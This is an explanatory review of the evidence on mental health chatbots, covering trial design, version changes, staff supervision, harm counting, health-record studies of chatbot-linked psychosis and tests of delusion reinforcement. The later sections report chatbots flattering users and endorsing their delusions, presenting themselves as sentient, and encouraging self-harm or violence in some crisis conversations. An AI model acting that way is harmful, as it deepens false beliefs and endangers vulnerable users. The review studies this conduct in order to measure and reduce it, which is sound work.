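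Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, raised this problem in a letter about a review of language models in mental health care. The letter cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. The test did not measure counselling skill, but the drop shows how much a model can change under one name. The reviewers, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), agreed in *Authors' Reply*, but pointed out that the treatments combined in a review are rarely identical in any field. This is also true of human therapy, but a therapist can still follow a treatment manual from 2015, while nobody outside a company can run a model it has withdrawn.

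### Human supervision during trials

Trained staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted participants to correct the bad ones. Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

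Kai's software screened students' messages for signs of acute distress, flagged conversations that needed attention, and automatically supplied crisis hotline numbers. Licensed clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student directly. Reichman University says Kai's human support team is available around the clock.

If a company released Therabot without supervision, the average benefit would probably remain. Suppose each of the 28 interventions went to a different person and lowered that person's depression score by 3 points. Averaged over all 106 people in the group, that reduction would explain 28 × 3 / 106, or about 0.8 points, of the 3.5-point advantage over the waiting list. The interventions probably contributed less, because correcting a piece of medical advice would rarely relieve depression that much. Participants may also have trusted Therabot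 more because they knew that researchers were watching, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

The trial's safety record would not carry over to a product without staff monitoring. Without staff, nobody would have corrected the 13 inappropriate replies, and the software alone would have had to handle the 15 safety concerns. At the same rates, 100,000 similar users would raise about 14,000 safety concerns and send about 25 million messages over a period as long as the trial. Reading those messages at ten seconds each would occupy more than 200 full-time staff for eight weeks.

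Kai's arrangement is cheaper because clinicians read only the flagged conversations, but they would miss a harmful reply to a message that did not look alarming. A Vermont law signed in June 2026 requires more oversight than either trial provided. A licensed professional must check any mental health advice that AI writes before patients see it (Valley News, 2026).

As of August 2026, Therabot existed only inside approved research studies. Valley News reports that two unrelated products use the same name. One is a GPT-4 tool that analyses chat logs for relationship problems, and the other is a wellness app with mood tracking. The Dartmouth trial provides no evidence for either of them. Jacobson has also rejected the claim that the trial validates commercial therapy apps. He expects few of them to have trained researchers monitoring conversations.

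### How participants differ from users

Veeva's copy of the Therabot trial's registry entry, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, lists the people the investigators planned to exclude. The other two trials in this table had broader exclusions.

| | Therabot | Kai | ChatMind and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Advertisements on Meta's platforms | Social media, university mailing lists and advertisements | Instagram advertisements, emails and notifications in a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company |
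| People excluded | Those in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis | Those with psychosis, acute suicidality or another severe condition, and those in psychotherapy or on psychiatric medication | Those in treatment for any psychiatric condition |
| Encouragement | Daily prompts for four weeks | Automated reminders, and advice to use Kai at least three times a week | Emails twice a week, and instructions to hold three conversations a week |

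General-purpose chatbots don't screen their users in this way, and people in severe distress are especially likely to turn to them for help. A trial that excludes people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts can't show that the product is safe for the people a bad reply could hurt most. Such exclusions may barely affect the average benefit. Of the 1,032 people assessed for the Kai trial, the investigators excluded only 33 for reasons such as a severe disorder or current psychotherapy. Including those 33 would barely have changed the average anxiety score, but even one serious harm among them would have altered the trial's safety results.

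People who answer an advertisement for a chatbot trial tend to like the idea of using one. Participants in Kuta's trial rated their attitude to AI at an average of 3.05 on a scale where 4 meant enthusiastic. About 60% of participants in the Therabot trial had at least a bachelor's degree, according to the National Elf Service, and around 27% were already receiving treatment.

If researchers know how the effect differs between groups of people, they can estimate it for a different mix of users. In the Kai trial, the estimated effect on anxiety was 2.92 points among lonelier students and 1.14 points among less lonely ones. If p is the share of lonelier people among a product's users, the expected average effect is

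$$p \times 2.92 + (1 - p) \times 1.14$$

The same product would have an effect of 2.6 points if 80% of its users were in the lonelier group, and 1.5 points if 20% were. Reweighting works only for traits that the investigators recorded and for people they admitted. The Kai trial gives no estimate for people with psychosis, so reweighting cannot produce one.

Rewards and reminders also make trials different from ordinary use. Academic credit in the Kai trial and payment for surveys in the Limbic trial may have attracted people who would never have looked for such an app. Therabot's advantage in depression did not shrink in the four weeks after the daily prompts stopped. This is encouraging for a product that prompts people for a month and then stops, but we can't infer from it what would happen to people who never got prompts.

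### Purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots

Therabot's results are weak evidence about ChatGPT, even though both generate their replies. Heinz told Valley News that there is "a big difference" between using Therabot and using ChatGPT for mental health symptoms. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot on material written to match good therapeutic practice, runs it on university-controlled servers and says it never optimises the chatbot for engagement for its own sake. ChatGPT has different training and instructions, and no researcher reads its conversations as they happen.

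Nobody has compared Therabot with ChatGPT, so we can't conclude that Therabot works better. Kuta's trial compared another purpose-built chatbot with ChatGPT and found no clear difference.

That trial is also weak evidence about how ChatGPT affects the people who ordinarily confide in it. Kuta and colleagues asked participants to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot, for at least ten minutes, three times a week. Someone who starts confiding in ChatGPT after a break-up, at 3 a.m. and midway through a long conversation about something else, is using it quite differently.

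Evidence of harm from one product may also not apply to another. If ChatGPT gives a dangerous reply in a test, a therapy app built on the same model may do the same, or its filters may catch the reply. The result is a good reason to test the app itself, which is the only way to find out.

### Keeping evidence current

The simplest way to know what a trial tested is to freeze the product and record its details. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* (2026), a framework for dietary advice from AI, lists details to record that would also suit mental health chatbots. The list includes the provider, the model and its version, the dates of access, the system instructions, the settings that control randomness, and any sources the software looks up. A trial of a therapy chatbot should also record the filters, the reminder schedule and the duties of human staff.

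Investigators can freeze the model when they run it themselves, as the Dartmouth team does, but this is much harder with a commercial service. *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health* (2026) cites one study in which the investigators encountered unannounced updates and found that replies varied between peak and off-peak hours.

When investigators can't freeze the product, they can log which version answered each message. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) shows that this is possible even with ordinary use. The model version was recorded for each of 15,555 real health conversations, which let the researchers compare safety across versions. A single major model accounted for 93% of the conversations. People who used different versions may have asked different questions, however, so the comparison is less fair than a randomised one.

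#### Fixed tests before and after an update

A fixed test set is a collection of messages or conversations that developers give to both the old and the new version. Running it takes hours instead of months, and it is most useful for safety, because newer models are not always safer. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), newer models were generally safer, but xAI's Grok was an exception.

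A small test set can easily miss a deterioration. Suppose the old version fails 4 of 200 test conversations and the new one fails 10, including 2 that the old version also failed. The update has then fixed 2 failures and introduced 8. If the update made no real difference, each of those 10 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The result could therefore be chance, even though the failure rate has more than doubled. With 1,000 conversations and the same proportions, the split would be 40 to 10, which would almost never happen by chance. Developers should also run each conversation several times, because a model can answer the same message differently, and keep some conversations secret so that nobody can tune the product to pass them.

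*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) tried a compact test on ChatGPT 5.4, which had to choose between pairs of sensitive concepts. The model gave the same answer whenever a pair came up again. A test needs that stability to detect a change in the model, but the study covered one model in one session, so it doesn't show that the test would catch a harmful update.

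#### Randomised comparisons of versions

Fixed tests measure replies, so they can't show whether people feel better. Developers can test that by randomly assigning users to the old or new version. The blinded Woebot trial by Campellone and colleagues used this design but did not report symptoms. Showing that a new version is no more than 0.2 standard deviations worse than the old one would take about 392 people per group. Few universities could recruit that many for every update, but a company with many users could ask them to volunteer each time.

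A series of such comparisons can miss a slow decline. Three updates that are each 0.2 standard deviations worse than the version before could all pass, but together they would make the product 0.6 standard deviations worse, which is more than the average benefit of chatbots for depression. Developers should therefore also compare the new version with the one from the original trial. If that version no longer exists, they can compare the new version with whatever the original comparison group received.

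#### When a new trial is needed

The dietary framework accepts a partial retest only if a change is isolated and can't affect clinical decisions. Changes to the model, its instructions, its safety rules or its intended users require repeating the affected tests, and sometimes all of them. A similar rule for mental health chatbots might be:

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| A new colour scheme, or a repair that can't affect replies | Log it |
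| A safety filter or crisis message | Fixed tests, including harmless conversations that the filter might wrongly block |
| Memory or reminders | Fixed tests for memory, and a randomised comparison of old and new |
| The model or its system instructions | Fixed tests, then a randomised comparison |
| A new therapy, a new group of users, or the removal of human supervision | A new trial |

The boundaries in this table are debatable. A model update may affect the average benefit less than the table implies, since pooled trials have found no clear difference even between scripted and generative chatbots. But those comparisons were imprecise, and an update could make a model more dangerous for a few people without changing the average benefit.

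#### Urgent safety fixes

In *Trials of Intervention Principles*, Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015) objected to freezing software during trials because it locks in defects and prevents improvement. They proposed testing the principles behind a product while the software continues to change. This approach works better for an app whose lessons stay the same after a redesign than for a generative chatbot, where an update can change what users are told. The objection to freezing is strongest when a defect is dangerous. If a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, investigators can't leave it running until the trial ends.

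A sensible protocol would let the developers fix a problem at once, provided that they log what they changed and when, and run the fixed set of tests as soon as possible. The analysis can then separate people who finished before the fix, people who were using the chatbot when it happened and people who joined later. Each group should be compared with people who entered the comparison group over the same period, so that the comparison still rests on random assignment. These separate estimates will be less precise than the overall one. The log is also useful if the fix makes things worse, because the developers can restore the previous version only if someone has kept a copy.

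## Counting harms in trials and health records

Researchers rarely check thoroughly for harm in chatbot trials, and even careful trials are too small to detect the rarest harms. Most of what researchers know about chatbots and delusions therefore comes from health records, reports on individual patients, and figures that companies publish about their own users.

### Which harms to look for

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers. The 32 papers without new data, such as editorials and theoretical pieces, named 22 types of risk. These include suicidal crises, emotional dependence, data leaks, covert marketing and the sudden shutdown of a service that people rely on. Some, such as false information and flattery, are chatbot faults that could lead to harm.

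The number of papers that mention a risk is a poor guide to how often it happens. Thirteen papers raised privacy and nine raised the danger to suicidal, psychotic and other high-risk people, but Diel and colleagues concluded that the actual rates remain unclear. Empirical work has not established them either. Of the 29 studies the team found on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to set questions or invented scenarios. These tests show what a chatbot may write, but not whether it harms anyone who reads it.

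A trial of a mental health chatbot should look for at least these five harms:

| Harm | What investigators can record | Why a trial may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening symptoms | How many people in each group get worse by a set amount | The average can improve anyway, and people who feel worse may leave |
| Suicidal crisis | Answers to direct questions, emergency visits | Many trials exclude people at risk |
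| Dependence | Compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people | Developers may count heavy use as a success |
| Delayed care | When people in each group first see a professional | Follow-up is too short |
| New or worse delusions or mania | Clinical interviews, hospital admissions, relatives' accounts | It is rare, and the person may not see a problem |

Some harms build up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from people even though no single reply looks unsafe. Delayed care is even harder to see because it is something that did not happen. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that a chatbot may postpone referral to a human as someone becomes more depressed or suicidal. Investigators can check for this by asking both groups in a trial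 about visits to a therapist, as in the Mindsurf trial in Mexico.

The usual questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, contain no questions about delusions or mania. A person who is becoming manic may feel wonderful and full of energy, so their depression score could well fall, and researchers would count them as a success.

### How trials collect harms

Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of the 39 chatbot trials they reviewed reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps in general reported adverse events. Those that did were more likely to involve people with schizophrenia or apps that monitor symptoms.

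An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a trial, whatever its cause. Investigators can wait for participants to report one, or they can ask everyone. Waiting is unreliable when software delivers the treatment, because participants may never speak to staff, and someone upset by the chatbot may stop using it. Asking everyone finds far more events, most of which have nothing to do with the chatbot. A company that asks everyone may therefore make its chatbot look more harmful than that of a company that doesn't ask, unless readers compare the chatbot group with the comparison group in the same trial.

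That comparison is fair only if investigators look equally hard for harm in both groups. Therabot's staff could step in over safety concerns because they read users' messages, but they had no such way to notice that someone on the waiting list was suicidal. Investigators therefore can't judge from these interventions whether Therabot raised or lowered the risk. To find out, they would have to ask both groups the same questions at the same times.

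#### Deterioration rates

The simplest measure of harm uses data that nearly every trial already has. Investigators choose a threshold in advance, such as a rise of 5 points on the PHQ-9, and count how many people in each group exceed it. This can reveal harm that doesn't show up in the average. If 95 of 100 users improve by 7 points and the other five get worse by 10, the group still improves by an average of 6.15 points.

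The 2024 review of app trials pooled 13 groups of app users and found that 6.7% deteriorated. Some of these users would have got worse anyway, as the rise in anxiety among students without Kai suggests, so this figure alone does not show that apps harm anyone.

Comparing the two groups solves that problem but takes a lot of people. Suppose that 6.7% of the comparison group deteriorates and the chatbot doubles the rate to 13.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial needs about

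$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.067 \times 0.933 + 0.134 \times 0.866)}{(0.134 - 0.067)^2} \approx 312$$

people per group. The largest trial in a clinical population that Sohn and colleagues reviewed had 210 people altogether. Most chatbot trials could therefore miss a doubling of the most common harm, even with perfect records.

#### Questionnaires, safety boards and reporting rules

Symptom scores don't cover dependence, hopelessness about treatment or distressing memories that a conversation stirred up. Psychotherapy researchers have questionnaires for these, such as the Negative Effects Questionnaire, on which people report whether each listed effect happened, how bad it was, and whether they blame the treatment or something else. People often can't tell what caused an effect, so the last answer is of limited use. Someone who has come to believe that a chatbot is revealing secret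 truths won't report this as a side effect. A trial should therefore add a short interview with a clinician and, with the participant's permission, a call to a relative.

An independent safety board reviews harms while the trial is running. Its members have no stake in the product, and they can see results by group that the investigators cannot. Before enrolment, they agree on what would make them pause the trial, such as a clear excess of suicidal crises among chatbot users. If the chatbot is generative, they also need the conversations and the log of software changes to tell whether a bad reply was an isolated case or began with an update. The board can also make awkward judgements in place of the developer, such as whether a hospital admission was related to the chatbot.

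Under the harms extension to CONSORT, the standard guidance on reporting randomised trials, investigators should define the harms they looked for, explain whether they collected data on them systematically, and give the numbers for each group. If they saw no harms, they should report that too. When a paper doesn't mention harms, readers can't tell whether none occurred or the investigators didn't check for them.

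### The rule of three

Even when investigators ask everyone and find nothing, the true rate may not be zero. If a harm affects a proportion p of users, the chance that n users all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the upper end of a 95% confidence range. If a particular harm occurred in none of the chatbot users in these trials, its true rate could still be as high as this:

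| Trial | Chatbot users | Highest likely rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded Woebot trial, generative version | 81 | 3.7% |
| Therabot | 106 | 2.8% |
| Kai | 336 | 0.9% |
| All depression trials pooled by Sohn and colleagues, if half the participants had a chatbot | 3,700 | 0.08% |

At a rate of 2.8%, 28,000 of every million users would be harmed. The last row is also too optimistic, because most of those trials had no systematic way of detecting harms.

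The rule also gives the number of participants a trial needs to detect a rare harm. At one American medical centre, chatbot use appeared to worsen psychosis in 0.013% of patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that rare, a trial needs about 3 / 0.00013, or 23,000, participants using the chatbot. The centre's figure covers more than three years of records, so an eight-week trial would probably need many times more people.

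A single case of psychosis among chatbot users would be weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, because people also develop psychosis without chatbots. If 0.013% of a comparison group developed psychosis and the chatbot doubled that rate, a trial would need about 181,000 people per group to detect the difference, so a university is unlikely to run one.

### Two studies of health records

Hospitals hold records on far more people than any trial could enrol. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, so they searched the centre's records. The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes how they looked for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", kept patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis, and had three raters read the notes. The final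 version appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026.

The search left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes. According to Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a Russian account of the study, the raters judged that the chatbot had reinforced existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 harmful cases, was the subject of the delusion in six, and had helped to build up a harmful story through repeated exchanges in one. It had apparently set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

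The Danish study, published in February 2026, was broader. A team in Aarhus searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. Two assessors then looked for any sign that a chatbot might have harmed a patient's mental health, and found one in 38 patients.

| | Vanderbilt | Aarhus |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 215,712 | 53,974 |
| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 |
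| What counted | Psychosis that chatbot use appeared to worsen | Any possible harm to mental health |
| Cases | 28 (0.013%) | 38 (0.070%) |
| Cases of psychosis or delusions | 28 (0.013%) | 11 (0.020%) |

The Danish proportion is more than five times the American one, mostly because the two teams counted different harms. The 38 Danish cases include suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six), eating disorders (five) and smaller numbers of mania, compulsions and other problems. For delusions alone, the proportions are 0.020% in the Danish study and 0.013% in the American one. With only 11 Danish cases of delusions, chance could easily explain the remaining difference. So could differences in the patients, the search terms or the criteria, since the Danish team required only that harm was possible.

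#### Why neither figure is a rate among users

Both teams divided by all patients, including those who had never used a chatbot. They could also count only the harms that a clinician had heard about and written down. The recorded proportion is therefore roughly

$$\text{recorded} = \text{share who use chatbots} \times \text{share of users harmed} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

and only the left side is known. If half of Vanderbilt's patients used chatbots and the notes captured every case, 0.013% would mean that 0.026% of users came to harm. If a fifth used chatbots and the notes captured one case in ten, it would mean 0.65%, which is 25 times as many. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* points out that estimates of chatbot use among psychiatric patients are largely absent. Even a patient who mentions using a chatbot may not reveal what they told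 it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". The study probably did miss cases, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. But the counts could also be too high, because an assessor might wrongly blame ChatGPT when a patient who used it was becoming psychotic anyway. The Danish team also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to relieve loneliness. The counts of 38 and 32 don't show that harm is more common than benefit, because clinicians have more reason to write down a problem.

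John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist and one of Diel's co-authors, doubts that there is a wave of cases. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he says that after reading the news he expected to see many such patients in his clinic, but they never came. His experience is largely consistent with Vanderbilt's figure of one patient in 7,700, since most psychiatrists would see no cases even if the true rate were several times higher.

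#### First episodes and GPT-4o

At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks people in the early stages are vulnerable because they badly want to understand what is happening to them (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026).

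That is plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations. The 28 patients were also younger than the others, and younger people use chatbots more. Clinicians may also take a fuller history when someone first becomes psychotic, which would make them more likely to hear about chatbot use. The raters used a scheme that nobody had validated clinically, and all the patients came from one medical centre.

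The investigators also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users. That period made up about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The excess fits the idea that a more flattering model did more harm, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were also growing throughout the period. Østergaard attributes part of a similar rise in Denmark to greater awareness among staff.

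### What a single case can show

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a Danish patient in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on personal matters. Within eight weeks he had severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

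This case shows that a severe episode can develop during heavy chatbot use in someone with no known vulnerability, so a warning addressed only to people with a diagnosis would not have reached him. It also suggests signs to look for in other patients, such as a shift from practical to personal conversations.

The case report can't show that the patient would have stayed well without ChatGPT. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, sometimes with no family history, and stress and lost sleep can bring it on. It also makes people talkative and full of plans, so his heavy use of ChatGPT may have been partly a symptom. His recovery doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the episode, since manic episodes usually end. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the notion that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, which is fair if "supports" means "is consistent with". Østergaard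 proposed in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, so he has something like an allegiance to the idea.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case, a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief, but she had also been sleeping badly. In another case, reported in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians decided that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

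A single case is much stronger evidence when the cause leaves a physical trace, which a flattering conversation does not. PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* describes a man who began a health experiment after consulting ChatGPT, then became paranoid and started hallucinating. He had bromide poisoning, a known and reversible cause of psychosis. Doctors could explain his illness from his case alone, although how much the chatbot contributed is less certain.

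### Developers' own figures

Companies can see conversations that never reach a doctor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, describes changes to how ChatGPT handles distress and estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble. About 0.07% of weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to City AM's *ChatGPT*. The estimate for signs of suicidal planning or intent was about 0.15%, more than a million people a week.

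The figures come from software that sorts conversations into categories, and Diel and colleagues note that nobody outside OpenAI has verified them. Because the signs are so rare, small errors can greatly distort the figures. If the software wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 users, it would produce a figure of 0.07% even if nobody was psychotic or manic. It could also miss all but the most obvious cases, which would make the figure far too low.

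Even a perfect count would measure how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. It would include someone who was already delusional and received a sensible reply. The 0.07% figure also can't be meaningfully compared with Vanderbilt's 0.013%, because the first is the share of all users who show possible signs in a single week, and the second is the share of patients, over more than three years, whose chatbot use appeared to make a diagnosed psychosis worse.

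These figures would be much more useful if OpenAI let outside clinicians label a random sample of conversations, including some that the software had not flagged. The clinicians could then estimate how many cases the software misses and how many it flags wrongly. Repeating the count with the same method after each update would also show whether the numbers were rising.

### Testing whether chatbots cause the illness

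Heavy chatbot use might cause illness, result from it, or share a cause with it, such as insomnia or isolation. All three explanations can be true of the same person. In one theory Diel and colleagues describe, the chatbot agrees with a user's belief, the user returns more convinced, and the chatbot agrees again. The useful question is then how much milder the illness would have been without the chatbot.

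Some evidence suggests that distress comes before dependence on chatbots. Diel and colleagues cite a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. They also cite a randomised trial with 981 participants in which people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes. The trial did not randomise the amount of use, so this association has the same weakness as a developer's claim that heavy users improve most. Neither study was about psychosis, and *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that existing reports cannot establish whether chatbots cause or worsen it.

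#### Comparing periods in one person's life

One design uses only people who became ill and compares different periods in each person's life. Suppose that researchers obtain a year of chat logs from 60 people admitted to hospital with psychosis. Weeks of heavy use make up 10% of the time, but 18 of the 60 admissions fall in those weeks. The rate of admission in heavy weeks, relative to other weeks, is

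$$\frac{18 / 10}{42 / 90} \approx 3.9$$

Genes, upbringing and personality can't explain this difference, because they are the same in both kinds of week. The design also needs only dozens of patients instead of hundreds of thousands.

But it does not rule out illness as the cause of the heavy use. Someone in the early stages of mania may type all night and enter hospital a week later. Researchers could partly address this by counting only use before the first signs of illness, as dated by relatives or medical notes. Chat logs would help establish the order of events, including whether the user or the chatbot first raised a false idea. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that researchers in California are pursuing this.

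Changes that companies impose on all users avoid this problem better. When a developer withdraws an overly agreeable model, all its users lose it on the same day, regardless of their health. If admissions then fell among that product's users but not among users of other chatbots, illness would be unlikely to explain the difference. To make this comparison, researchers would need hospital records of which chatbot patients used, and few hospitals collect that information.

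#### Randomising safety features

Assigning people to a chatbot designed to encourage delusions would be unethical. But a developer with a new safety feature, such as a prompt to take a break after hours of intense conversation, could give it to a random half of users first and leave the product unchanged for the other half.

If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and the feature would cut this by a fifth, detecting the difference would take about 504,000 people per group. A university could not recruit that many, but the two groups together would make up only about one in 800 ChatGPT users. Chats alone are an unreliable measure of the outcome, however, because a user who finds that ChatGPT now questions a delusion may stop mentioning it or take it to another chatbot, and the software would record an improvement. At least some users would therefore have to agree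 to let researchers check their health records.

A trial in people at high risk would be far smaller. The clinicians who reported the substance-induced case suggest discussing a plan with patients to restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis. Researchers could randomly assign such plans to chatbot users recovering from a first episode of psychosis. With about 290 people per group, the trial could detect a drop in relapse within a year from 30% without a plan to 20% with one. A clear reduction would be good evidence that chatbot use had been making some of these patients worse, provided that staff gave both groups equal attention. A null result would be harder to interpret, since patients can easily open a chatbot they have promised to avoid.

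## Testing whether a chatbot reinforces delusions

To find out whether a chatbot makes delusions worse, testing the model is much quicker than studying patients. Researchers give it messages from a real or invented person with a false belief and check whether it agrees. These tests can catch dangerous replies before any user receives them.

### How a chatbot could strengthen a false belief

Diel and colleagues describe the proposed mechanism as a loop in which a user voices a belief, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns more convinced. The chatbot may also elaborate, for example by giving the idea a technical name or explaining why it matters. After a few rounds, the conversation contains several messages that present the idea as true, and a language model tends to continue that pattern.

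*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who was discussing physics with a chatbot and received a wrong explanation. The user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. Another user, who was discussing whether the AI was sentient, presented articles and friends' accounts as evidence that it was not, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence.

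Even a careful reasoner could get caught in this loop by overestimating how strongly the chatbot's agreement supports an idea. Suppose someone gives an idea a 10% chance of being right and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. If they treat each agreement as fresh evidence, each one doubles the odds. After four agreements, the odds have gone from 1:9 to 16:9, and the person is 64% sure. But if the chatbot agrees with nearly everything, those four agreements are almost no evidence that the idea is right.

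Researchers call this habit of agreeing with users and flattering them sycophancy. It comes partly from training on human approval. People pick which of two replies they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people prefer agreement to correction even slightly more often than they should, training rewards agreement. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls sycophancy the primary mechanism linking chatbots to delusion reinforcement, and cites evidence that training a model to be warm makes it more likely to validate incorrect beliefs. Stanford University's account of the transcript research (2026) adds that models also make things up, so a chatbot can supply the false idea as well as endorse it.

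### What real transcripts contain

Moore's team obtained chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Some came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers listed 28 behaviours and used a Gemini model to label each message for them.

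| Behaviour | Share of that speaker's messages, averaged across participants |
|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% |

After a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same point. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to express romantic interest.

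The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged violence in 17% or 33% of cases; the paper gives both figures. These encouragement rates may be too high. When the researchers checked ten messages that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence, a majority of human raters agreed with only three of the labels, and the result was the same for facilitating self-harm.

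The logs are good evidence that chatbots have repeatedly endorsed delusions during real episodes. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Many of them had also contributed logs, and Moore's team reports that the interviews matched the logs. But the logs can't show how often this happens, because the researchers left out any that had no sign of delusions. They also don't show that the chatbot's agreement caused the delusions. The researchers didn't compare these people with others who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well, and some of the behaviours, such as encouragement, are common in ordinary conversations.

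### Three ways to test a model

| Design | What the model receives | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | One message expressing a delusion | Cheap and easy to repeat | Misses anything that builds up over a conversation |
| Simulated user | Messages from another model playing a person with a delusion | The simulated user reacts to each reply | Real people may write and react differently |
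| Replay test | A real conversation, up to a message that needs a reply | Real messages, identical for every model | The user can't react to the new reply |

Early benchmarks used invented conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models confirmed delusions in one 2025 benchmark, and that every model that researcher Sam Paech tested reinforced them. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a single simulated history to examine how an existing conversation changes a model's replies.

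A fixed script is a compromise between a single prompt and a simulated user. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The fictional user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and moved from odd experiences to psychotic beliefs, some of them about AI. Four trained psychology students rated how each model interpreted the situation. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated it as a possible mental health problem. GPT-4o first did so on day 22. GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7 but never advised the user to spend less time talking to it. The study ran only one conversation per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

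### Simulated users in Lost in Delusion

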